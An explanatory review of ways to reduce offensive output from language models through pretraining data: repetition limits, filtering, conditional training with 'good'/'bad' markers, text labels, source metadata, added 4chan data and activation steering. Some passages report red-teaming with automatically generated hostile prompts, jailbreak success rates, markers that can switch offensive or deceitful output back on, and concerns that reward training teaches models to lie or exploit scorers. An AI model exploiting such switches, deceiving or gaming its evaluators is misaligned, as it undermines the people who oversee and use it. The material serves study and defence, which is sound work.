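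loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that remains however large the model and the data are. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, so enlarging only the model or only the data soon brings little benefit.

Many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Training a smaller model for longer takes more data, but the finished model needs less computing each time someone uses it. DeepSeek reports that its V4-Pro model trained on more than 32 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion parameters for each token. That is over 650 training tokens per active parameter.

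A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much repeated tokens help. Two of the models had 8.7 billion parameters each and the same training length of 178 billion tokens. One trained on 178 billion different tokens once, and the other trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

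From these runs the researchers derived a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, then

effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15)).

The 15 is an estimate from the experiments. Early repeats count almost in full and later ones count less and less, so repetition can never make a corpus worth more than 16 times its size.

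Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and plans to train on 10 trillion. A filter for offensive text keeps 60%, or 6 trillion, and the developer still trains on 10 trillion. The model then makes 1.67 passes through the filtered corpus, so R is 0.67. The second part of the formula comes to 3.9 trillion, and the effective data is 9.9 trillion tokens. Filtering out 40% of the text therefore reduces the effective amount of data by only about 1%.

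The result changes if the developer was already planning to repeat the corpus.

| Training budget | Passes, full corpus | Passes, filtered corpus | Effective data, full | Effective data, filtered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1 | 1.7 | 10.0 trillion | 9.9 trillion | −1% |
| 40 trillion | 4 | 6.7 | 37.2 trillion | 34.3 trillion | −8% |
| 100 trillion | 10 | 16.7 | 77.7 trillion | 64.3 trillion | −17% |

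The same filter therefore takes away much less effective data from a developer with text to spare than from one who has already trained on all of it several times. With a budget of 10 trillion tokens, even a filter as strict as DeepMind's tightest, which kept 22%, would reduce the effective data by only about 9%. This calculation assumes that all tokens are equally useful, so it leaves out any harm from losing particular subjects.

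More recent work supports the first row of the table but raises doubts about the others. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated data directly with fresh data instead of relying on a fitted formula. A token in the second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a fresh one after four or five passes, whereas the 2023 formula puts its value at about 88% after five. In roughly a quarter of the runs they could check, repetition left the model worse than a single pass, which cannot happen under the 2023 formula.

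Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repeating data grows with the number of extra passes and shrinks with the number of different tokens per parameter. A larger model can therefore repeat a fixed corpus, such as one left after filtering, fewer times. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. With more tokens per parameter, repeated data stays useful for longer, and at 300 tokens per parameter a repeated token kept half its value for about ten passes. Heavily trained models like DeepSeek's may therefore lose less from repetition than the results at 20 tokens per parameter suggest, though nearly all of this evidence comes from much smaller models.

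The order of repetition also matters. Models did worse when they were trained on one part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on to the next. A developer who has to repeat filtered text should therefore train on all of it before repeating any.

A better corpus can make up for a lot of repetition. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, with a version containing only the top tenth of its documents, as ranked by a quality classifier. Ten passes through the small corpus produced better models than one pass through the large one. This required stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorisation. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, the average score over 22 tasks was 0.550 after one pass through the quality-filtered data and 0.523 after ten.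 Without the stronger weight decay, the score after ten passes was 0.489.

These results don't fully apply to filtering offensive text. A quality filter removes pages that teach a model little, so the remaining pages are better on average and worth repeating in training. A filter for offensiveness can remove well-written books and news, and the remaining text may be no better than the original for training a model to answer questions.

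Developers can also replace lost text with code or synthetic text. Muennighoff and colleagues filled up to half of a training budget with Python code without lowering scores on language tasks. Arcee, an American AI company, used more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text to train its Trinity Large model, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*. Some researchers have a model rewrite harmful pages.

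### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that the world's public, human-written text is equivalent to about 300 trillion training tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text of sufficient quality and allows for some repetition. If corpora kept growing at the expected rate, developers would probably use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

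An earlier version of the same forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues later raised their estimate because carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models could be trained on the same text several times. Both reasons are relevant to removing offensive text, since the usable stock depends on good filtering and developers can reuse the text that a filter leaves.

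Present corpora are much smaller than the central estimate of the stock. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for the model of that name, and Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports 30 trillion for the main training stage of a Microsoft model. DeepSeek's 32 trillion is about a tenth of the estimated stock. A filter that kept only 60% of the stock would leave 180 trillion tokens, or 60 trillion at the low end of the interval. Even the lower figure is nearly twice what DeepSeek used. But these corpora include code and synthetic text, and no developer has collected all public text, so a particular company can run short much sooner.

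### The case that the loss hardly matters

Many developers have good reason not to worry about how much text a filter removes, because ordinary web text is plentiful. Arize, a software company that summarised Microsoft's report on its model, writes that Microsoft trained the model without using more than half of the available web text. Scarce mathematical text, about 300 billion tokens in all, appeared more than five times, and code made up 54.6% of the final mixture. A filter for offensive language would remove very little mathematics or code, and Microsoft could replace lost web pages with unused ones.

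Quality filters have also already removed far more text from most corpora than any filter for offensiveness would. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes a web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, of which a standard set of filters keeps 3.8 trillion, or less than 2%. RefinedWeb's looser rules keep about 31 trillion, or 13%. Some developers filter the same corpus twice. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main training stage of 10 trillion tokens, followed by another trillion from the part of that corpus that passed a much stricter quality threshold.

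The losses from the two kinds of filter add up. A developer who wanted to train on 32 trillion tokens with only the 3.8 trillion would need more than eight passes. If a filter for offensive text then removed another 40%, the developer would need 14 passes, and the effective data would fall by 15% under the 2023 formula. Relaxing the quality filter slightly would avoid most of this loss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* projects that discarding no text would be the best choice only at about 10³⁰ training operations, some 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current runs.

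A narrow filter would remove much less than 40% of the data. The mildest filter in the 2023 study removed 2% of C4 without measurably harming question answering, but it didn't make the model's outputs less offensive. The reduction was still modest with 5% removed and became substantial only at 14%. If only a few percent of web pages are toxic, as Mendu and colleagues found, a more precise classifier than Perspective might achieve the same reduction while removing much less data.

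The argument that there is plenty of data also doesn't apply to every language. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a filtered web corpus may contain only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. By their formula, training on those tokens repeatedly can be worth at most as much as training on 1.6 billion unique tokens. A filter that kept 60% of the text would lower that limit to 960 million, and a developer working in Basque has no unused pages to replace what was removed.

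## Labelling offensive text instead of removing it: conditional training

Labelling keeps the harmless text that a filter would delete along with the offensive parts. The main method is conditional training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ordinary training, filtering and three other methods.

A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus for toxicity. The developer puts a special marker, called a control token, in front of each sentence. The marker is "good" if the score is below a threshold and "bad" if it is above. The model trains on all of the text, including the markers. When people use the model, the developer starts each output with the "good" marker and sets the probability of the "bad" marker to zero, so the model can't switch to it.

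The table shows how a threshold of 0.3 affects an invented customer review. The review's three sentences have an average score of 0.33, so a filter applied to whole documents deletes it.

| Sentence | Score | Filtering | Conditional training | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bus was forty minutes late. | 0.01 | Deleted | Learned after "good" | Learned |
| The driver is a useless idiot. | 0.96 | Deleted | Learned after "bad" | Made less likely |
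| The company has refunded my ticket. | 0.02 | Deleted | Learned after "good" | Learned |

Earlier researchers had usually marked whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences worked substantially better. One advantage is that the model trains on polite sentences that follow rude ones, as in the review, and can learn to continue politely from a rude passage. A document filter removes those examples along with the insult.

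### The four training objectives

Let P be the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and let s₁ to sₙ be the sentences of a document. Ordinary training adjusts the model to raise

Σ ln P(sᵢ | earlier sentences).

The model should give each sentence as high a probability as possible, given the sentences before it. This sum is the document's total loss with the sign reversed.

Filtering uses the same sum but sets it to zero for some documents:

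Σ ln P(sᵢ | earlier sentences) if the document's average toxicity is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

A document above the threshold therefore has no effect on the model.

Conditional training adds a marker cᵢ in front of each sentence and raises

Σ [ ln P(cᵢ | earlier text) + ln P(sᵢ | cᵢ, earlier text) ].

The first term trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The second trains it to predict the sentence given the marker. The model therefore learns to roughly classify offensive text and to generate both good and bad sentences.

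Unlikelihood training uses no markers. It treats good sentences in the ordinary way and pushes down the probability of each token w in the bad ones:

Σ ln P(sᵢ | earlier text) over good sentences + α × Σ ln(1 − P(w | earlier text)) over tokens in bad sentences.

α sets the weight of the second part. If the model gives a token in a bad sentence a probability of 0.9, that token contributes ln 0.1, or about −2.3. At a probability of 0.1 it contributes only −0.1, so training lowers the probability. The penalty applies to every token in the sentence, including "the driver is", which may harm the model's ordinary English.

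Korbak and colleagues also tried two methods that give offensive sentences less weight. The simpler one multiplies each sentence's weight by e^(−T/β), where T is its toxicity score. They set β = 1, so even a sentence with the highest possible score keeps 37% of its weight. Both methods reduced offensive outputs only slightly.

### What the "good" marker leaves out

A simple mixture shows why conditional training should work. Suppose a share q of the sentences in a corpus comes from an offensive source B, and the rest comes from a harmless source G. Ordinary training teaches the model to imitate the whole mixture:

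P(sentence) = q × B(sentence) + (1 − q) × G(sentence).

If the labels are perfect, every sentence that follows a "good" marker comes from G. The model's best prediction after that marker is then

P(sentence | good) = G(sentence).

The offensive part has dropped out, although the model has still learned it under the other marker.

Real classifiers miss some offensive sentences, which then carry the "good" marker. If r is the recall and f the false-positive rate, the offensive share of the text marked "good" is

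q(1 − r) / [ q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f) ].

Suppose that 5% of sentences are offensive, and that the classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. About 1.2% of the sentences marked "good" would then be offensive. A filter that used the same labels to delete individual sentences would leave the same share, so labelling offers no extra protection against offensive text that the classifier misses.

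Missed labels do more harm when the prompt is offensive. Suppose a certain insulting phrase starts a fifth of offensive sentences but only one in a thousand harmless ones, and a user types that phrase for the model to complete.

| Model | Chance of an offensive sentence, no prompt | Chance after the insulting phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5% | 91% |
| Conditional training, after "good" | 1.2% | 70% |

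Without a prompt, the "good" marker cuts the risk of offensive output by about three quarters, but after the insult it cuts the risk by less than a quarter. Most of the training sentences that began with the insult and carried a "good" marker were offensive ones the classifier had missed, so the model learned to finish such sentences offensively. The example assumes that the classifier misses all kinds of offensive sentence equally often. If it rarely misses those that begin with the insult, the marker will reduce the risk much more.

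When a classifier wrongly marks a sentence about a gay couple as "bad", the model still learns the facts and vocabulary in it, which a filter would have removed. But the developer never lets the model write from the "bad" marker, so the model will avoid such sentences. If a classifier marks half of all harmless sentences about gay people as "bad" but only a tenth of other harmless sentences, the model will write about gay people a little more than half as often as it should. Labelling therefore preserves the model's ability to understand such sentences better than its tendency to write them. A developer who tests only how well the model reads could miss this.

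### The 2023 test

Korbak and colleagues trained small models, each with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, the mixed corpus that Longpre and colleagues also used. They scored the training sentences with Detoxify. To test a model, they had it write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and averaged the texts' Detoxify scores.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction of more than 90%. If nearly all outputs score close to either 0 or 1, roughly one text in 70 was offensive with ordinary training and one in 900 with conditional training. Filtering had the second-lowest average. Scores for both conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further.

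Conditional training did this without making the model noticeably less able. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, was slightly higher than with ordinary training, while every other method lowered it. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the conditional model also scored closest to the ordinary one. The researchers also compared the models' predictions with those of GPT-3, a far larger model, and by this measure conditional training had the best balance of low toxicity and ability. Its outputs were somewhat less varied.

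Conditional training did less well on computer code. The researchers used the same methods to train models to follow a Python style guide, and filtering produced the code that followed it most closely. Filtering was also the only method to match ordinary training on one measure of whether the code worked. The results for offensive language may therefore not apply to every kind of unwanted text.

The paper lists an extremely low threshold, 0.00056, apparently a toxicity probability, so a sentence that Detoxify scored as 99.9% likely to be harmless still received the "bad" marker. The filter used a similar threshold, 0.00078, for the average score of a document. Labelling this strict marks many harmless sentences as bad. It is encouraging that the model kept its abilities despite this, since the false positives remained in its training text.

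If the model wrote only the kind of sentence it had seen after "good", its average score should be below 0.00056. The actual average was about twice that, which suggests that the marker did not completely separate the two kinds of text. The comparison is rough, because Detoxify scored single sentences during training and whole outputs during the test. As in DeepMind's experiment, the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the outputs, which probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat.

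### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

The researchers then used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to try to provoke the models into writing offensive text. They started with prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that had already provoked several models. The target model wrote 512 continuations of each prompt, and Detoxify scored them. InstructGPT then received four prompts, with the most effective ones more likely to be chosen, and wrote 20 new ones in the same style. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model.

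Conditional training and filtering both made models much more resistant than ordinary training did to prompts meant to draw out toxic text. The most effective prompts against the ordinary model were strings of abuse, which produced continuations with an average toxicity of 0.96. The most effective prompts against the conditional model produced an average of only 0.16.

But the average score kept rising from round to round for every method, with no clear plateau after ten rounds, so a persistent attacker could presumably have pushed it higher. This is roughly what the mixture example suggests, since an abusive prompt leads the model back to the offensive sentences that carried the wrong marker. The test also put the prompt directly after the "good" marker. Abuse seldom follows that marker in the training data, so the model had few examples to learn from of abuse being continued politely.

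Unlikelihood training was the most robust method by a wide margin. Its worst prompts scored around 0.01 or less. But it also had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, so a developer who used it would get a more robust model that is worse at ordinary English.

With InstructGPT, only the prompt could change, while the researchers controlled the markers. Someone who downloads a model trained this way can deliberately get offensive text by starting from the "bad" marker. Filtering leaves no such marker to use, although a user can still train the downloaded model further on offensive text.

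### Labels from the start or near the end

Developers would save a lot of labelling if they could train a model normally and add markers only near the end. Korbak and colleagues trained a model on ordinary text for the first 50% or 90% of its training, then switched to labelled text for the rest. Neither version matched the model trained with markers throughout. The paper gives exact scores for a parallel experiment on personal information such as email addresses, where lower is again better. The model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when markers were used only for the second half and 0.0023 when they were used only for the last tenth.

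In an informal summary with the same title, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers suggest a "Fresh Start Hypothesis" that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it forgets bad behaviour. They admit that the evidence is not strong. Their experiment changed both the timing and the amount of labelled text, because a model given markers only at the end trains on far fewer of them. The late versions also had to learn two new tokens, and toxicity and general ability both got worse for the first 100 million tokens after the markers were introduced. The researchers tried reinforcement learning, which companies use to train chatbots from human ratings, but left it out because their results were poor. The experiment therefore shows that late markers are worse than early ones, but it doesn't show that early markers are better than a modern chatbot's post-training.

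The timing partly explains why markers barely helped GPT-2 in *RealToxicityPrompts*, since Gehman and colleagues added them only after pretraining. They also marked whole documents instead of sentences. Because they drew the 150,000 documents at random from a corpus in which 2.1% were offensive, only about 3,000 would have carried the offensive marker, so GPT-2 had little opportunity to learn what it meant. The two studies' results also differ partly because Korbak and colleagues averaged all outputs, while toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25.

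### NVIDIA's labels in plain English

At NVIDIA, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested labels on larger models and with the stricter measure in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They divided a corpus into 2,000-token pieces and scored each with Perspective. Their first method, MEDA, puts a score in front of the text, such as "toxicity: 0.1". The second, INST, uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." When people use the model, the developer puts the non-toxic label in front of every prompt.

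Unlike Korbak and colleagues' method, INST left most of the corpus unlabelled. It put the toxic label on 90% of the pieces that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, and the non-toxic label on 90% of those that scored below 0.1. The other 65% of the corpus, including every piece that scored in between, had no label. In the filtered models' training corpus, harmless text replaced every piece that scored above 0.5, about 4% of the total.

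The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations for models trained on about 300 billion tokens, with offensive and inoffensive prompts combined.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Filtered | INST, no label on the prompt | INST, non-toxic label on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

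INST lowered the probability by an average of 61% across the smaller models and by 69.5% at 8.3 billion parameters. MEDA lowered it by 54%. The method did not weaken as models grew, which Korbak and colleagues could not have shown because they tested only one very small size. Nearly all of the benefit depends on the label in front of the prompt. Without the label, the INST models were more offensive than the filtered ones.

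The comparison with filtering is biased towards INST, because its non-toxic label marks text that scores below 0.1, whereas the filter keeps everything up to 0.5. A fair comparison would use a filter that kept only text below 0.1, but that would remove about 65% of the corpus. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.35 on their smallest model, and the probability fell to 0.23, against 0.15 for INST. DeepMind's results suggest that an even stricter filter would have narrowed the gap further. Labels still have a practical advantage, because a developer can hold the outputs to a very strict standard without throwing away most of the training text.

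INST barely changed scores on five tests of general ability. Prabhumoye and colleagues also compared it with DExperts, a steering method that uses two extra models, one trained on offensive text and one on inoffensive text. DExperts lowered the toxicity probability slightly more, by 69.5% compared with 63.5% for the 1.3-billion-parameter INST model. But it cut accuracy on the general tests by 15%, while INST cut it by 1.3%.

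The results on recognising offensive text are less clear. Both labelling and filtering improved recognition a little on average, which seems to contradict the losses Longpre and colleagues found. But the smaller models scored between 48 and 57, where guessing gives 50, so the differences mean little. At 8.3 billion parameters, the scores were 54.7 for ordinary training, 61.0 for filtering and 61.7 for INST. Filtering seems to have done well because the researchers replaced the removed text. When they deleted offensive documents without replacing them, recognition fell by 8%.

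Simple labels worked better than detailed ones. Exact scores, such as 0.67, lowered the toxicity probability by only 7%, compared with 36% for the two rounded values, probably because the model sees each exact score far less often. Labelling only a small part of the corpus can also be enough. In one comparison, a version of INST that put the non-toxic label on just 3.8% of the pieces lowered the probability by 60%, compared with 63% for the full version, but in another it lowered it by only 27%, compared with 60%. Korbak and colleagues report that Google's developers also got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a large model from 2023.

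Plain-English labels are easier to misuse than special tokens, because a developer can stop users from entering a special token but anyone can type "This is a toxic post." Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the toxic label can make the model produce offensive text and that classifier errors would weaken the method.

### Labels that show where a text came from

A developer can also avoid the classifier by labelling each page with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used a method they call MeCo. They put the website's name in front of every document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without labels.

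MeCo was designed mainly to train better models with less text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo reached the same average score on ten tests after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 240 billion. MeCo improved models of every size tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although limited resources allowed only one run for each.

Gao and colleagues tested for offensive language using Korbak and colleagues' procedure, scoring 4,096 generated texts with Detoxify. When they started each text with English Wikipedia's web address, the model trained with source labels had an average toxicity several times lower than the ordinary model's. The address also reduced the toxicity of the ordinary model, which was trained without these labels, but by less.

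Source labels take almost no work to add, because web corpora usually include each page's address. They also avoid the errors classifiers make on dialect and quoted slurs. But an address is weak evidence of whether a particular page is offensive, and a model that imitates Wikipedia to avoid giving offense also takes on its subjects and style, which don't suit requests such as help with a love letter.

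The test also used no prompts, and results from an older model suggest that this matters. CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from 2019, was trained with a control token for each source. Gehman and colleagues found that its Wikipedia token made unprompted text much less offensive but helped little when the model was given a prompt. With offensive prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.82 with the Wikipedia token and 0.85 with the token for general web links. With inoffensive prompts, the figures were 0.44 and 0.50 respectively. MeCo might do better, but the published result does not show that it would stay inoffensive after an offensive prompt.

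### From insults to deceit

Roger Dearnaley, a machine-learning engineer, has argued that developers should use conditional training on traits much more serious than rudeness. A developer would mark training passages where the writer is deceitful, seeking power or planning a crime. The model would learn in detail what deceit looks like, and the developer would block the deceit marker whenever the model is in use.

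Dearnaley favours this approach because finding lies in old human text should be easier than catching a highly capable model in a lie, especially if training has rewarded the model for fooling whoever checks its answers. The people who wrote the old text were not trying to get past this particular classifier. Since the model learns to predict the markers, a developer could also check how probable the deceit marker was just before blocking it, and see when a prompt was making a lie more likely. Other markers could be adjustable, so that a novelist's assistant might write sexual scenes and a customer-service bot might not.

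Korbak and his co-authors hypothesise that conditional training is less likely than reinforcement learning to make a model exploit mistakes in the scoring. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest score it can get, whereas conditional training only teaches it to imitate text that scored well enough. In conditional training, the model also learns from a fixed corpus and cannot influence its own training data. They expect that developers would still need some reinforcement learning to produce a useful assistant, but perhaps less of it.

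Deceit, however, is much harder to label than rudeness. A classifier can recognize an insult from the text alone, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the writer believed. The classifier would catch clumsy lies most easily and miss the most convincing ones, which would then be marked as honest. Missed labels would have worse consequences here than with offensive text, because the model could learn to lie convincingly under the honest marker.

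A model also needs to be able to talk about deceit, for example to warn a user about a fraud. Dearnaley therefore proposes marking only lies, not reports of them, so "Alice said that Bob was lying" would carry no deceit marker if Alice really said it. This requires a classifier that can reliably tell lies from reports of lies. Mendu and colleagues' classifier often failed to make the equivalent distinction even for hateful statements.

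The markers also act as a switch that a bug, or a thief who obtained the model, could use to turn on criminal or deceitful behaviour. Dearnaley accepts that nobody should release such a model for download, and suggests training a second model to copy the first with the dangerous markers permanently off. The argument covers only deceit that a model learns from people. If lying earns a higher reward during later training, the model may learn to lie in ways that look nothing like the marked examples.

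### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects have mostly taken the idea in new directions instead of repeating the 2023 experiment at scale. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept harmful documents in the corpus and had another model write short comments on them. Each comment follows a special "assistant" marker and judges the preceding text in the first person, according to a written set of values. The model commented on every document that a classifier rated as harmful and on an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of documents in total. In post-training, the researchers taught the pretrained model to answer users in the voice of those comments.

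Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, about 150 times as many as in the 2023 test. They compared models trained as usual, models trained without the harmful documents, and models trained with comments added either throughout pretraining or only in its final stage. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request, worked less often on every version trained with comments than on the ordinary and filtered models. This is some evidence for labelling text instead of deleting it, although the comments explain what is wrong with a passage and so give a model far more information than a one-word marker. The tests measured moral choices and compliance with harmful requests, not rudeness.

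The experiment also separates timing from quantity, which the 2023 study did not, because the late version learned from the same comments as the early one. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. The gap was only about 4 points for smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may understate the value of starting early. But for resisting jailbreaks, late comments worked at least as well as early ones. Whether developers need to label a whole corpus may therefore depend on which of these behaviours they care about.

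The resistance to jailbreaks also collapsed in all the models when the researchers replaced the special marker with the plain word "assistant", and the models with comments lost the most. Further training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in safety data equal to 5% of the chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

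Post-training can also erase differences that pretraining created. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied text about AI systems rather than offensive text. It added synthetic documents describing well-behaved AI, with and without first filtering out existing discussion of AI. Filtering helped the base models slightly, but the difference largely disappeared after post-training. Korbak and colleagues and NVIDIA measured only base models, so their large reductions in toxicity may shrink after post-training turns the model into a polite assistant.

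Other researchers have moved the labels to post-training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), developers take training examples that show an unwanted trait and add an instruction to show it, such as "You write every response in capitals". They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Like the "bad" marker, the instruction gives the model a reason for the trait, so the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. A single instruction reduced unwanted side effects of the training data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small model add-on that already produces the trait. The basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but also lost more of the wanted one.

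The trait can still come back if a user's prompt resembles the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to limit this by giving the clean examples their own prompts, which are neutral, unrelated to the trait, or instructions not to show it. In one experiment, where the wanted trait was writing in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals, this narrowed the range of prompts that brought the unwanted trait back. Developers who label offensive text in plain English could use the same approach, since they can't stop a user from typing something close to the toxic label.

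## Adding offensive text on purpose: the 4chan experiment

Labelling keeps offensive text in the corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further by adding offensive text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very few rules, to a corpus that others had already cleaned. The team expected the models to be ruder at first but easier to make polite afterwards.

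Part of their reasoning was that filtered models are worse at recognising offence, as Longpre and colleagues had found. Earlier studies had also shown that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind offensive outputs without removing it. Even so, post-training might work better on a model with a clear internal representation of offensiveness.

### Concepts that share a direction

A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, and the further the point lies in a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some overlap.

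The overlap matters for steering, which shifts the activations while the model writes. Let h be the activations and v the direction for offensiveness, with length 1. In simplified form, steering subtracts some amount α of that direction:

h′ = h − αv.

If u is the direction for another concept, its strength changes from u · h to

u · h′ = u · h − α(u · v).

When the two directions are at right angles, u · v is zero and removing offensiveness doesn't affect the other concept. If u · v is 0.8, the other concept loses 0.8 units for every unit of offensiveness removed. For example, if the other concept is football, removing offensiveness will also make the model worse at writing about football.

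Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept, ignoring the sign:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i.

Three concepts spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the pair has an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17. Steering can then change the third concept with little damage, but it can't do the same for either concept in the pair. The hypothesis is that a concept rarely seen in training ends up close to others, like the pair. Offensiveness would be such a concept in a filtered corpus.

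The researchers first tried this on a toy model with only four dimensions, which had to learn 12 short repeating sequences from three sources. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be smaller than

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)],

which is 0.43 here, so some entanglement was unavoidable. They varied how much data one source supplied and trained ten models for each amount. When that source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

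Work on full language models supports parts of this account. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo and colleagues, 2025) studied facts such as which city is a country's capital, and found that the more often a fact's two terms appeared together in the training text, the better a linear rule described how the model linked them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 groups of concepts and found a strong correlation (0.86 to 0.90) between how directly a model's activations expressed a concept and how well steering worked on it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that models become steerable gradually during training, and at different times for different concepts. None of these papers shows that training on more offensive text makes offensiveness easier to suppress, which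 the 4chan experiment was meant to test.

### The same clean text with more and more 4chan

Li and colleagues trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. Every model received the same amount of text from C4, about 20 billion tokens. The researchers added posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, raising their share of the training data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each mixture.

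The "clean" corpus was C4, which is already filtered, although DeepMind found that Perspective gives 0.6% of its documents a score of 0.5 or more. The experiment therefore compares a filtered corpus with the same corpus plus a large amount of abusive text, rather than with an unfiltered corpus. An ordinary unfiltered corpus probably lies between the 0% and 5% mixtures, if Mendu and colleagues are right that 2% to 4% of web pages are toxic.

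The added posts had little effect on the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% when the data contained no 4chan text and 32.8% when it contained 20%. Guessing gives 25%. The models also got better at recognising offensive statements in ToxiGen, the collection of subtle remarks about minorities, as the share of 4chan text rose.

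The researchers looked for a clearer internal representation using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish offensive from inoffensive text using only a model's activations. If a straight boundary can separate the two kinds of text, the model represents the difference in a form that steering can use. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, small components that pass information between words. The researchers trained a probe on each head with 8,960 ToxiGen statements that people had rated.

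Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than those on the clean model by only about one percentage point, though this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues put more weight on the heads with the most accurate probes, because their steering method changes only 30 of the 384 heads. The 4chan model had more heads with high probe accuracy.

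However, probe accuracy measures only how well a model separates offensive from inoffensive text. It does not measure entanglement, which is how far the direction for offensiveness overlaps with those for other concepts. The researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model, so their explanation for the larger models remains a hypothesis.

Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's direction for offensiveness. They counted about six offensive tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model, and took this as a sign of better understanding. The second list also includes "Jew" and "Jews" next to "stupid" and "worst". Group names often appear with abuse on that board, and the model seems to have learned the association. Steering away from such a direction could make a model avoid writing about Jewish people at all. Xu and colleagues found the same problem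 with earlier methods, but Li and colleagues did not test for it.

### Steering and preference training

The researchers tried several ways to make each model polite, including a prompt instruction to be respectful and unbiased, and steering at three strengths. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Companies use versions of both in post-training.

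The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Perspective scored the outputs from 0 to 100, where higher is more offensive. The last two columns show the loss on ordinary web text, to check whether the method has damaged the model.

| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
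|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
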